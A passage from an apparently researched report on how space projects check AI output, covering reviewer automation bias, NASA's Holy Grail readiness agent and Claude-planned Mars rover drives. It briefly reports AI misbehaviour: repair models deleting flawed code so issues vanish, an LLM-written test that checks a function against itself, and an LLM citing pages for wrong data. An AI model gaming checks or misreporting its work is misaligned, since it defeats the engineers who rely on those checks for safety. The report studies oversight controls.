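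Showing uncertainty has better experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, these doctors saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average verdict of three LLMs from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real but could be small, and because the researchers tested the benchmark figure and the case-by-case signals together, it is unclear which helped.

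The search found no test of whether links to sources help reviewers catch errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* covers a related idea, and reports that showing the reasons for an AI's recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. A page number lets an engineer check the source, but it may also reassure engineers who never open the page.

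A list of error types seems to help people catch AI errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts examined LLM answers to scholarly questions. Only one expert noticed made-up citation details without help, but eight did when they used a structured list of possible errors. They used the list in a second phase, so practice may explain part of the gain.

Labelling text as AI-generated looks less useful. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, planted faults in human-written code and labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. The label increased the time reviewers spent but not their scrutiny.

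Two other remedies remain largely untested for LLM output. The search found no test of whether regularly planting errors keeps reviewers alert, although the experiments show that planted errors are a good way to measure how many errors reviewers catch. The search also found no measured result for adding a second human reviewer.

### Models that review other models

Since human reviewers are slow and expensive, projects may want a second LLM to check the first. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs as reviewers of assurance cases. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed four published cases, for an infusion pump, a messaging server and two driving systems, all written by people rather than LLMs.

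The models produced 960 reviews, and one of the researchers rated each from 1 (best) to 5 for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 did best when it had step-by-step instructions and a worked example. Its reviews then averaged about 1.2 for informativeness but 2.7 for usefulness, so a well-explained objection was often not much help.

The infusion pump's assurance case contained a real mistake. It used the label G3 for two claims, that the pump's design prevents overdoses and that it prevents underdoses. Only the second claim had evidence. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the first as unsupported, but Gemini flagged both.

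All four models sometimes made things up, and all missed some unfinished claims and some duplicate labels, which ordinary software could find reliably. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they couldn't calculate a catch rate, but they concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers planted errors in a table of facts taken from research documents and asked an LLM to check it. The LLM caught one of ten wrong dates, one of four irrelevant passages, and none of the 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped with those of other cells. It also cited page numbers in support of the swapped cells.

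Using a model as the checker worked much better in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026). An LLM answered questions using medical guidelines, a verifier model checked each claim against retrieved passages, and the system corrected what the verifier rejected. Genuine errors fell from 284 to 32, although only about half of the verifier's objections were right. Such a verifier could still be useful to a project if people then review its objections. But the verifier in the study compared claims with a text that contained the answer. A model that compares the valve summary with the test report can't find a problem that the report leaves out.

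Two models may make the same errors because much of their training text is the same, as in Bloomfield's count of defeaters. If they also work from the same retrieved passages, neither has the passages the search missed. Models from the same vendor may have even more in common. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) used a judge from the same model family as the system it judged, and acknowledges that the two could share a bias.

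A different vendor's model is therefore a better checker, but it isn't fully independent. The four models that reviewed assurance cases came from three companies and still failed in similar ways. However, their ratings of the same cases agreed only about as much as expected by chance, so comparing their answers could expose some errors.

### Eight hundred statements

Suppose an LLM drafts a readiness package with 800 statements, of which 40 (5 percent) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors finds 32 and misses 8.

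An 80% detection rate is high compared with the results of these experiments. At the rates in *EduPanel*, the reviewer would miss about 22 of the 40 errors and also reject 76 correct statements.

If one reviewer catches 80 percent of 40 errors, 8 remain. A second reviewer who also catches 80 percent of errors would miss only one or two of those 8 if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated. The second reviewer will probably miss more, because the first has already removed the errors that are easy to see.

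Now suppose that 30 of the errors are easy and 10 are hard, and that each reviewer catches every easy error but only 20 percent of the hard ones. Each reviewer working alone still catches 32 of the 40 errors, or 80 percent.

| | Errors in the draft | Left after the first reviewer | Left after the second, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the reviewers' misses are unrelated | 40 | 8 | 1.6 |
| If 10 errors are hard for both | 40 | 8 | 6.4 |

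In the second row, all 8 errors that pass the first reviewer are hard, so the second removes only 20 percent of them. A third reviewer of the same kind would still leave about five. If both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, the second removes none.

How hard an error is to catch often depends on what evidence the reviewer has. If the draft and the test report both give a closing time that someone copied incorrectly from the raw data, two reviewers who compare the draft with the report will both miss the error, whether they are engineers or LLMs. An engineer who opens the raw data could find it in a minute, so a second reviewer with different evidence can be far more useful than one who repeats the first check. Neither reviewer's catch rate covers information missing from the draft, such as the seal's batch number.

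## AI in use: Artemis II readiness reviews and Mars rover drives

In December 2025, the Mars rover Perseverance drove two routes planned by an AI model. In April 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, after NASA's safety engineers used an AI agent called Holy Grail to prepare for the launch decision. The hardware on both missions, and the crew of Artemis II, depended on how people used the AI's output. The published accounts describe fairly well what the AI produced, but are much less complete on what people checked before relying on it.

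### Ten sets of records for one decision

Before a crewed flight, NASA teams review hazard reports, risk analyses, abort procedures, waivers and launch commit criteria (the conditions that must hold for a countdown to continue). Troy LeBlanc, chief information officer of the Johnson Space Center, said in a speech published by ACT-IAC that the records for Artemis II were spread over at least ten "data domains", each with its own format, structure and owners.

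In the invented valve example, the waiver might be in one domain, the hazard report in another, the cold test in a third, and the rule that stops the countdown if the valve sticks in a fourth. A safety engineer needs all four to determine whether the slow valve matters on launch day. According to LeBlanc, questions like this used to take weeks to answer.

His team built Holy Grail in November 2025 for the safety and mission assurance office of the Moon to Mars Program, which runs the Artemis flights. It had to meet several requirements:

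- answer questions in plain language within seconds;
- read spreadsheets, PDFs and whatever other formats the data owners used;
- cite its sources;
- resolve discrepancies between records;
- produce figures and tables almost immediately;
- let international and commercial partners log in securely.

Because of the last requirement, the team built the agent on Luna, a cloud platform that NASA already used to work with partners. Luna also hosts a tool that helps with export control and a simulated lunar surface where Japan's space agency can drive a simulated rover. LeBlanc told FedScoop that the agent uses Google's AI but that NASA developed the system itself (*From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI*).

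*Securing the next Moon Age*, a blog post by the software company Chainguard, describes what appears to be the same tool under the name "Artemis SMA AI Agent" (SMA is safety and mission assurance). Users type questions into ChatGSFC, a chat program that passes them to agents on Luna. Luna controls who may see which data.

That control is necessary because partners' records can be confidential. But if the agent searches only what the user is allowed to see, two engineers could ask the same question and get different lists of risks. An engineer without access to one supplier's hazard reports would need a warning that the answer omits them.

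### Relationships that nobody mapped in advance

A data engineer connecting ten sets of records would normally first write a schema, which defines the fields in each set and how they correspond. For example, a schema would match "Haz. ref." in the waiver spreadsheet to "Report number" in the hazard database. LeBlanc's team didn't write one. Holy Grail instead built a unified ontology, a description of the kinds of things in the records and how they relate, while it was answering.

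Suppose the invented valve is listed as "fuel isolation valve 2" in the waiver, as "engine compartment shutoff valve" in the hazard report, and only by part number in the launch rule. The agent would have to infer from the surrounding text that all three refer to the same valve. If it succeeds, it can tell the engineer that a part with a waiver also appears in a fire hazard report and a launch rule. Nobody has to spend months mapping the fields, and the agent can still work when a supplier changes its spreadsheet.

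The agent could also link the waiver to the wrong valve or to nothing. These are the same errors as false and missing trace links, and LLMs made many of both in the trace-link tests. A written schema can contain errors too, but an engineer can review it once, correct it and put it under configuration control. An agent that infers the relationships anew for each question may not infer the same ones each time. NASA could save and review the relationships that Holy Grail finds, but LeBlanc did not mention doing so.

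The requirement to resolve discrepancies needs even more care. If one record gives the valve's closing time as 250 milliseconds and another as 262, the difference might come from a typing error or from the failed cold test. An agent that picks one value hides a discrepancy that a safety engineer should see. On Mars Climate Orbiter, the disagreement between two estimates of the spacecraft's path was the best warning anyone had. An agent should therefore report both values and their sources, and let the owners of the data decide which is right.

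Chainguard's post says the agent reconciled discrepancies in a database and used Google's Gemini model to write "new insights" into tables. If later questions draw on those tables, an early mistake by the AI could be used as a source. LeBlanc listed such feedback loops among the risks of AI, along with made-up answers and leaks of confidential data. His remedies were governance, records of where data came from, and training staff to be sceptical.

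### Recommendation or information?

Early in his account, LeBlanc said that the agent prepares a "risk-based recommendation" on whether it is safe to fly. A little later he said that it "doesn't actually answer a go or no-go question" but provides the data, and that it doesn't replace people's judgement.

The statements can be reconciled if "recommendation" was a loose word for a summary of risks, or if the agent drafts a recommendation that engineers are free to change. NASA has not published an example of the output, so outsiders can't tell which he meant. The difference matters for authority, as three invented answers about the valve show:

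| Answer from an agent | What is left for the engineer | Who weighs the risk first |
|---|---|---|
| "Three open waivers are linked to fire hazards, including the one for VLV-08." | Read all three and look for others | The engineer |
| "The waiver for VLV-08 relies on a cold test of one unit." | Decide whether an 18-millisecond reserve is enough | The engineer |
| "The waiver for VLV-08 is a low risk. Recommend go." | Agree or disagree | The agent |

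To give the third answer, the agent has to decide how much evidence is enough and how much risk to the crew is acceptable. NASA reserves those decisions for named people. The safety engineer would still have formal authority to overrule the agent, but she would be signing for a judgement that she had only reviewed. The experiments on code review and medical advice suggest that people who start from an AI's conclusion often stay close to it.

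The agent also creates briefing packages with references, which safety engineers can use to brief senior managers before the review. LeBlanc mentioned this as an advantage. It also means the AI's selection of risks can reach decision-makers before the formal meeting. Columbia's managers had largely made up their minds before they saw any analysis, so the first briefing may influence the decision more than the review itself.

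If the programme and the technical authorities use the same agent, their views of the risks may also be less independent than they are supposed to be. The agent could miss the same hazard report for both, and their agreement would then look more reassuring than it should. LeBlanc described the tool as help for the safety engineers and did not say whether the other technical authorities used it.

NASA's official position is closer to his second statement. In a podcast from NASA (2026), recorded a few weeks after the flight, acting chief AI officer Kevin Murphy said that the agency doesn't really have AI making decisions for it currently. Staff are accountable for the outcomes of their work, with or without AI, and should say so in a document if AI helped to summarise it. If NASA followed that advice for Artemis II, managers would have known that AI had contributed to their briefing, but they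 would still have needed to know which lines it wrote.

Murphy was more categorical in TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond*, saying that humans have the final say in fields such as space and medicine and that "AI cannot be held responsible for safety". This means a person takes the blame if a briefing is wrong, but that person still needs the time and evidence to find the error.

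### What is known about the checking

Citations let a safety engineer who doubts that three waivers are linked to fire hazards open each one and check. But "weeks to minutes" covers only the time to produce an answer, and LeBlanc gave no figure for checking time. If a briefing contains 60 statements and each takes five minutes to check against its source, the checking takes five hours. The whole process would still be much faster than several weeks, as long as someone does the checking.

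He also gave no error rate, and neither his speech nor FedScoop's report describes a test of the agent on questions whose answers engineers already knew. Chainguard's post calls the outputs "grounded and auditable", which means people could check them but doesn't show that anyone did. NASA may well have tested the agent thoroughly without publishing the results, but until it publishes some, outsiders can't tell how often Holy Grail is wrong.

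LeBlanc said that AI can find a small detail that people preparing for a readiness review might have missed. This is plausible, but he gave no example of Holy Grail doing so. It would help to have even a simple count from Artemis II of how many risks only the agent found and how many only the engineers found.

The weeks before launch were a demanding time to introduce such a tool. Hydrogen leaks delayed Artemis II from early February, and then a fault in the system that pressurises the upper stage's propellant forced NASA to return the rocket to its hangar, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026). NASA scheduled the flight readiness review for 11 and 12 March, soon after the repair. Records change quickly after a repair, so an agent that can repeat a search in seconds is especially useful then, but also especially likely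 to find an out-of-date report.

Over about six weeks up to 7 April, the AI tools on Luna processed about 19 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that an LLM reads and writes, with a peak of 1.27 billion in one day. This figure covers every AI tool on the platform and overstates how much material people consulted, because an agent may read the same hazard report again for each new question. It also does not show whether the answers were right.

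FedScoop found no entry containing "Holy Grail" or "Luna" in the 14 May version of NASA's public inventory of AI uses. The agent may be listed under another description, especially since Chainguard uses a different name for it. An outsider would check the inventory to learn whether NASA treats the tool as high-impact under the federal rules and what NASA has tested. NASA should make the entry easy to find because the tool helps prepare a decision about a crew's safety.

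### Two drives on Mars

The published record of the rover drives is better. Signals take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer Perseverance live. Engineers at JPL instead choose waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, send them to the rover and see the result later. For the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, they gave the job of choosing waypoints to Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* together give the following steps:

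1. JPL's engineers supplied Claude with data and experience from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude analysed pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera in orbit around Mars, along with data on the slope of the ground. It picked out features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft and revised it.
4. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL uses to program its rovers.
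5. Engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover's drivers also reviewed the route and made small changes.
6. JPL sent the commands, and Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

The two accounts differ on how much people contributed. JPL states that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" and used the same images and data that those planners rely on. Anthropic reports that the drivers divided the route more finely than Claude had at a narrow corridor, because ground-level pictures that Claude hadn't seen gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side.

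JPL may have meant only that no person helped to draw the first version of the route. But a reader could easily conclude that nobody worked on the route at all, and the press account *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* describes the drive as fully planned by AI, without manual input. Because Anthropic sells Claude and had good reason to leave out the correction, its version is more believable on this point.

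Claude had already reviewed its draft, but with the same overhead images it had used to plan the route. The drivers improved the plan because they had different evidence. It is unclear whether the simulation would have exposed a problem at the ripples, since a simulated rover can only encounter hazards that are in its map.

Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate using Claude this way will halve route-planning time. Neither account gives the planning time for the two drives or explains whether the estimate includes the drivers' review. JPL called the drives a demonstration. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (October 2026) still described rover planners on Earth as selecting the waypoints. By then the rover had covered 45 kilometres, and the two Claude-planned drives made up about 1 percent of that distance.

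### Why a route is easier to check

A bad route can strand a rover for good. The rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. The commands for Perseverance were therefore safety-critical, and JPL's engineers had to be confident in them before sending them. They had an easier task than anyone who has to check an AI's summary of the risks of a flight:

| | Rover route | Summary of flight risks |
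|---|---|---|
| What the AI produces | Positions and commands | Sentences, figures and tables |
| What people can compare it with | Pictures of the ground, slope data and a simulation | The records it cites, and everything it doesn't cite |
| If the AI overlooks something | A boulder is still in the pictures, on the path | The missing risk leaves no gap in the text |
| What people learn afterwards | Where the rover went, compared with the plan | Whether the flight was safe |

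The third row matters most. A simulation tests every metre of the route, whether or not Claude considered what was there, so the checkers don't have to ask Claude what it left out. For the risk summary, no simulator takes in ten sets of records and returns the complete list of risks.

Some of what an agent like Holy Grail produces can be checked almost as directly as a rover's route. For example, ordinary software can verify its count of the open waivers that refer to a hazard report, provided that the waivers record the hazard's number. A claim that the remaining risk is low can't be checked that way, because it may combine test results, engineering experience and an opinion about how much risk a crew should accept. Two competent engineers could reasonably disagree about it.

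### What a safe outcome shows

Artemis II's crew came home safely after ten days in space, and Perseverance reached the end of both routes. Both outcomes are weak evidence that the AI succeeded.

For Artemis II, the numbers can be worked out with invented risks. Suppose that before the flight there was a 20 percent chance that the agent's briefing had missed something serious. If it had, the chance of losing the crew was 1 in 50, and if it hadn't, the chance was 1 in 100. A safe return was then 98 percent likely with a bad briefing and 99 percent likely with a good one. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a bad briefing after a safe return:

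(0.20 × 0.98) / (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 0.198

The chance falls from 20 percent to 19.8 percent. The flight's success gives almost no information about the briefing, even though a bad one doubles the danger, because most flights succeed either way. Shuttle managers took safe landings after foam strikes as a sign that foam was harmless. An accident wouldn't prove the agent wrong either, because a crew can die from a risk that everyone knew about and accepted.

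On the rover drives, Perseverance's safe arrival tested Claude's waypoints, the drivers' changes and the rover's own navigation system, AutoNav, all together. AutoNav photographs the ground, maps hazards and steers around them between waypoints. The rover has used it for more than 90 percent of its total distance, and JPL's animation of the 10 December drive shows the alternative paths the rover was evaluating on the way. AutoNav could therefore have saved the rover from a poor waypoint without anyone counting that waypoint as an error by Claude.

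Two drives are also a very small sample. Even if Claude had worked alone, two successes would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 78 percent. It would take about 300 drives without a failure to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100 fail.

The routes contained about 45 ten-metre segments. JPL could learn much more from how many of these the drivers changed, and why, than from the rover's two arrivals. Anthropic says only that the changes were minor. JPL could also ask human planners and Claude to plan the same drives separately, then have other drivers compare the plans without knowing who made them. This would take some of the planners' time but would not put the rover at risk.

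### The other four hundred uses

Holy Grail and the Claude drives got further than most of NASA's AI projects. NASA slides list 427 uses in the agency's inventory, divided into those in development, in pilot and in production. Among agencies outside the Department of Defense, only the Department of Health and Human Services listed more. FedScoop found that the overwhelming majority of NASA's uses were in pilot or had not been deployed. According to NASA's *AI Inventory* page for 2026, many of the projects were still "in formulation or still in development".

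Murphy gave a higher number in the podcast, saying staff had submitted more than 600 uses. He didn't explain the difference, which might come from a newer round of submissions or from entries that NASA merged or left out. He said NASA lets researchers experiment freely but requires additional tests for uses that could affect safety, rights or significant decisions. He didn't say what those tests were or how many projects had passed them. FedScoop noted that agencies across the government varied a good deal in how they disclosed high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories.

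The number of entries is a poor measure of influence, because one entry may be a student's experiment and another a tool that prepares briefings for every crewed flight. Murphy told TechTarget that the Artemis campaign uses generative AI to comb through thousands of technical documents, requirements, simulations and telemetry streams, and that NASA is developing tools for risk management and engineering compliance. Together these cover a lot of safety-critical work, but he named no tools and gave no results.

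There is even less public evidence from outside NASA. The tools from EUMETSAT, the Aerospace Corporation and Starbound Space Solutions were all at an early stage. A search found no account from ESA, a launch company or a satellite maker that describes what an AI tool contributed to a real engineering decision, who checked it and who signed. Companies have good reasons not to publish such details, including trade secrets and export controls, so their engineers may still be using AI.

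Developers can publish measured results when they choose to. In late 2023, another AI-based system enabled Perseverance to plan its own activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) cites a paper that found the system had raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent. Although that system runs on the rover and isn't a tool for engineers, a readiness tool could also be measured, for instance by recording how long safety questions take to answer and how many of the answers engineers have to correct.

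The search also found no survey of how many space engineers use AI for requirements, trace links or safety documents, and the federal inventories can't provide that figure. A useful survey would ask engineers about the last time an AI tool gave them a wrong answer at work, and how they found out.

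## Controlling reliance on AI output in a project

A project can limit how far its engineers rely on AI without waiting for better evidence about the tools. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025), presented at the European Space Agency's *Software Product Assurance Conference 2025* (2025), proposes a way to do this. Seres works for Astra Labs, a German company that is building an AI application for the purpose.

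### Treating the LLM as an unqualified tool

The proposal covers software that teams develop under ECSS standards or DO-178C. Seres considers it currently infeasible to qualify an LLM under DO-330, so the aviation rule on tools requires the project to verify whatever the LLM produces. To do that, the project must know which material came from the LLM. He asks for full traceability of AI-generated data, so that people can distinguish it from human work, and for a record of whether anyone has reviewed each AI suggestion. The supplier should also declare the LLM in its software product assurance plan, which tells the customer how it will control software quality.

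Labels matter because readers may not recognise AI text. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, 2025) compared AI-written systems engineering documents with an expert's. When the prompts were careful, language-processing software could not tell the two apart, yet the AI versions contained serious failures that could be hard to detect. The models tested are now old, but text from newer ones is unlikely to be easier to recognise. The eye-tracking experiment on code review found that a label may not make reviewers more careful. Labels are most useful later, when a project discovers a fault in its AI output. If a team learns in June that its LLM mixes up system and valve requirements, it can use the labels to find everything the LLM has drafted since March.

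Seres gives the example of an engineer who asks an LLM to write tests for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test it writes runs the function on a reading of 1000, then calls the same function again to get the expected answer. The two results always match, so the test passes even if the function is wrong.

He considers 14 activities for at least partial automation, including requirements analysis, trace links, code, tests, problem reports and process assurance. The slides outline how Astra Labs' application, COMET, would handle them:

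1. Engineers keep their existing tools, and the application takes engineering data from them.
2. A "change engine" feeds changes into a digital model of the project.
3. AI models and a document generator work from that model.
4. COMET checks the results against the tasks that the process requires. The example is an automated check of requirements, with the critical design review as the milestone.
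5. The project receives documents that are ready for people to review.

Seres adds that somebody must select and verify the data that the LLM receives for each task, because an LLM that receives everything at once may overlook a safety requirement.

The controls in this proposal are sound, but the benefits are less certain. Seres lists fewer bugs, better traceability and lower costs over the life of a project as benefits. He takes these from a white paper on the benefits of DO-178C itself, then adds that AI achieves them faster but gives no measurements. His estimate of what LLMs can do relies on a March 2025 study by the research group METR, and newer models can do far more. Better models might make fewer errors, but a project would still need to know which documents they wrote.

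At the same conference, Rodríguez Dapena (2025), in *How To use AI solutions when engineering systems and software*, was more optimistic about engineering tasks and less so about assurance. She thinks AI can write requirements and check whether they are complete and consistent, but that people must still review thoroughly whether they are appropriate and feasible. She expects AI to give only some support for safety analyses and none yet for process checks, which are what COMET is for. This difference may arise because she was describing current support, while Seres was proposing a new application. She also gives no figures for her claim that AI doesn't jeopardise software quality.

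### Three questions

A project still has to decide how much checking each use of AI needs. The procedure below is inferred from the evidence on tools, anomalies and human reviewers, and nobody appears to have tested it. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) has a similar scheme, which classifies uses of LLMs by the LLM's autonomy, its impact and how well people can observe its output.

1. **What happens if the output is wrong?** If an error would only waste an engineer's time, the project can allow the use without further conditions. If an error could affect anything safety-critical, go on to the second question.
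2. **Will an independent step catch the error?** If so, the AI can produce a draft, and the project must make that step compulsory. If the step would catch only some errors, ask the third question about the rest.
3. **Can the reader check the output against its source?** If so, the reader must check every statement that the decision depends on. If not, the output may prompt questions, but nobody may use it as a reason for the decision.

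The answers should cover omissions as well as false statements, and omissions usually need an independent step.

A step is independent only if its result would change when the AI is wrong. Alice's test fails this condition because it takes its expected answer from the function it is supposed to test. A second LLM that reads the same retrieved passages may fail it too. NVIDIA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026) describes AI reviewers of software requirements, with people overseeing both the reviewers and any AI that generates the text. NVIDIA put its reviewer through tool classification under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. This is sensible because a reviewer that misses errors can do as much harm as a tool that introduces them.

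The AI also shouldn't decide whether to run the check. In *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), a team from Amazon and the car parts maker AUMOVIO gave developers a separate "verify" command that they could run on any code. In a two-week pilot with nine developers, it was the most-used of the three commands, and developers also ran it on code they had written themselves.

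The AI wrote its code using the same rules that the team later used to score it. Its C code scored better than the engineers' own, which Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute to how the checkers score code rather than to better code. They recommend established checking tools for production.

*Automated AI-Driven Code Repair* (Fonseca, Nunes and Silva, 2025) describes a prototype that reduced the number of issues in about 170,000 lines of spacecraft software from 33 to 8. Some of the other models tried appeared to do better, but they had deleted the code that contained the issues. Test coverage also fell, from 96 to 86.5 percent. Even a fix that passes the tests may change what the software does, so someone who knows the software's purpose has to read the fix.

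### Five outputs from the valve project

Here are the answers to the three questions for five things an AI tool might produce about the valve:

| AI output | If it is wrong | Independent step | Check against the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements summary | A reviewer gives the valve 500 milliseconds to close | None, unless someone reads the full requirements | Works for what it includes |
| Proposed trace link | The team closes SW-47 without a test | A separate search that starts from each hazard | Works for false links |
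| Suggested root cause | The project fixes the wrong part | A test that could rule the cause out | Weak, because the records may fit several causes |
| Draft waiver | The signers accept a risk they don't understand | The technical authorities' own look at the raw data | Works for figures |
| Readiness briefing | Managers never hear about a serious risk | A list of risks from an engineer who hasn't seen the draft | Works for what it includes |

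All five can affect safety, and none is fully checkable against its source. The project can still use them within limits:

| AI output | Permitted use | Check | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements summary | Preparing for a meeting and finding the right page | The reader opens the original before relying on any requirement | Nobody signs the summary; the propulsion lead signs the specification |
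| Proposed trace link | A candidate for the matrix | One engineer reads both ends; another searches for missing links | The responsible engineer, plus safety and mission assurance for links to hazards |
| Suggested root cause | One entry on the list of possible causes | The team runs a test that could rule it out | The lead investigator, with the technical authorities where safety is involved |
| Draft waiver | The history, references and layout | The propulsion lead writes the argument herself and checks each figure against the raw data | The project manager, with the agreement of the technical authorities |
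| Readiness briefing | Finding and describing records, without a recommendation | The presenter opens every cited record and compares the draft with the separate list of risks | The presenter signs the briefing; the usual officials sign the certificate |

Most of these signatures follow existing practice, but the separate safety signature on hazard links and the presenter's signature on the briefing are additions. The permitted uses and checks are inferences.

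The reason for limiting LLM use on the waiver is that, on Bloomfield's account, the propulsion lead can gain understanding by struggling with the argument for accepting 262 milliseconds. She would miss that understanding if an LLM wrote the argument, even though it could write a good one. An LLM can still assemble the test history, which would save her two hours.

Projects can also make AI output easier to check by restricting its form. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has built a tool for identifying hazards that limits what the LLM may do, sets checkpoints for the engineer and produces output in a standard format. The tool's developers found that simply asking an LLM to "list hazards" often gave results that were inconsistent in structure and hard to trace to their inputs.

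### One change to VLV-08

Suppose new thermal calculations show that the engine compartment can reach −45 °C, five degrees below the limit in VLV-08. The propulsion lead has to find out which documents depend on that limit before the project changes it.

She first makes her own list by following the trace links from VLV-08, searching by part number as well as by name, and ringing the valve supplier. She finds nine documents, then dates the list and saves it.

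She opens the AI's answer to the same question only after making her own list. It lists 11 documents, with the passage in each that depends on the temperature. One is about a different valve. Of the other ten, seven are already on her list and three are new to her, including the fatigue calculation for the spring, which assumed −40 °C.

The AI missed two documents that she had found. One was a launch rule that identifies the valve only by part number. The other was the most important document, the supplier's data sheet for the seal, which the AI had no permission to open. According to the data sheet, the seal is good only down to −42 °C, so the valve cannot meet the new requirement as it stands.

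One search found 10 relevant documents and the other found 9. Seven were in both, so together they found 12. The capture-recapture method for counting fish, which Bloomfield tried on defeaters, estimates the total at 10 × 9 / 7, or about 13, so one may be missing. That estimate is very rough, but it is a reason to ask a colleague in thermal engineering before closing the search.

The change also reopens the waiver, because a stiffer seal at −45 °C could use up the remaining reserve. The propulsion lead signs the assessment of what the change affects. The project manager and the engineering technical authority then decide on the new requirement as they would without AI.

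### What to record

Her assessment should include a record of how she used the AI. NASA already requires part of such a record in research proposals and award reports, where a team that uses AI must cite the program's name and version number, the date and time, and how it used the program (quoted in U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). The rule doesn't cover engineering documents, but a project could adopt it for them.

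For AI systems in general, Topic 8.25 of NASA's software handbook advises projects to keep every model, prompt, search configuration and tool definition under version control. Fonseca and colleagues did much of this in their prototype, which logs each prompt along with the AI's solution and explanation.

| Record | Entry for the change to VLV-08 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, date and time | NASA's rule for proposals |
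| Prompt and settings | The full question and the document stores searched | NASA's Topic 8.25 |
| Output | All 11 documents, including the wrong one | Fonseca and colleagues' prototype |
| Sources | The passages cited, the files opened and any the AI could not open | Inference |
| Independent search | The engineer's own list, dated before she saw the AI's | Inference |
| Review | What she accepted or rejected, and why | NASA's advice on AI-drafted documents; Seres's review status |
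| Signature | The propulsion lead | Existing practice |

The project has to keep the output itself, as it does with AI-written code. It also has to keep the list of files that the AI could not open, which is easy to forget but in this example would have led straight to the seal's data sheet.

*AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) argues more broadly for recording such things as they happen. It notes that engineers already use tools whose internal workings nobody has certified, and argues that this is acceptable as long as qualified people verify the results and a named person makes each statement. It also warns that projects often reconstruct their reasons for a decision just before a certification review. A record the propulsion lead writes on the day of the decision is more trustworthy than one she writes six months later, whether or not she used AI.

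### Three hundred links without an error

Checking every item may take too long, so projects will want to check a sample. Suppose an engineer draws 300 trace links at random and finds that all of them are correct. If the true error rate were 1 percent, each link would have a 99 percent chance of being correct, and the chance that all 300 were correct would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the error rate were 1 percent or more, a sample of 300 items would contain no errors less than 5 percent of the time. An engineer who checks 300 items and finds no errors can therefore state with about 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. Quality Digest (2017) gives a shortcut for this upper limit, called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of items checked. The exact formula, also from Quality Digest, gives a sample of 299.

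An error rate of one percent can still be too high. If the 300 links came from the invented matrix of 900, up to seven of the other 600 could be false at the same confidence level, and any of those could list a test as covering a hazard when it doesn't. To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000 for a large supply of links, the engineer would have to check about 3,000 links without finding an error, more than three times the number in the whole matrix.

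The sample also provides much weaker evidence about the links to hazards, which matter most. If 60 of the 900 links lead to hazards, a random 300 will contain about 20 of them. Even if those 20 contain no errors, six of the 60, or 10 percent, could still be false. A project should therefore check every link to a hazard and sample only the rest.

The calculation assumes that the engineer recognises every error she sees. In the experiments on human reviewers, people often missed half or more. If she catches only half, a sample of 300 in which she finds no errors supports a limit of about 2 percent instead of 1 percent. The standards organisation ASTM (2023) publishes a practice for samples that contain no defects, which allows for such mistakes in the calculation only when their rate is well understood or known. Few projects know how many errors their own reviewers miss, but they could estimate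 this by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

To estimate how many links are missing, the engineer has to draw a random sample of requirements and work out their links from scratch.

After a model update, the evidence about the 900 links that the old model drafted still holds. But a clean sample from the old model is no evidence about the next matrix if a new model drafts it, because a prompt that works with one model may fail with another, as the TraceLLM tests showed. A new prompt or a different set of documents can also change the error rate.

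NASA advises projects to plan for such changes by setting conditions for moving to a new model and keeping a way to go back to the old one. A project could use the 300 checked links as a first test of each new version, which would expose a serious decline within minutes. The project would still need to check a fresh sample of the new model's work, because a model that does well on old examples can do badly on a new subsystem.

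### Data that the AI may not see

Technical data about spacecraft often falls under US export controls, mainly the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Marshall University's *NASA Guidance on the Use of Generative AI in Proposals and Reports* says that NASA's science directorate prohibits anyone from uploading such data to publicly accessible AI systems.

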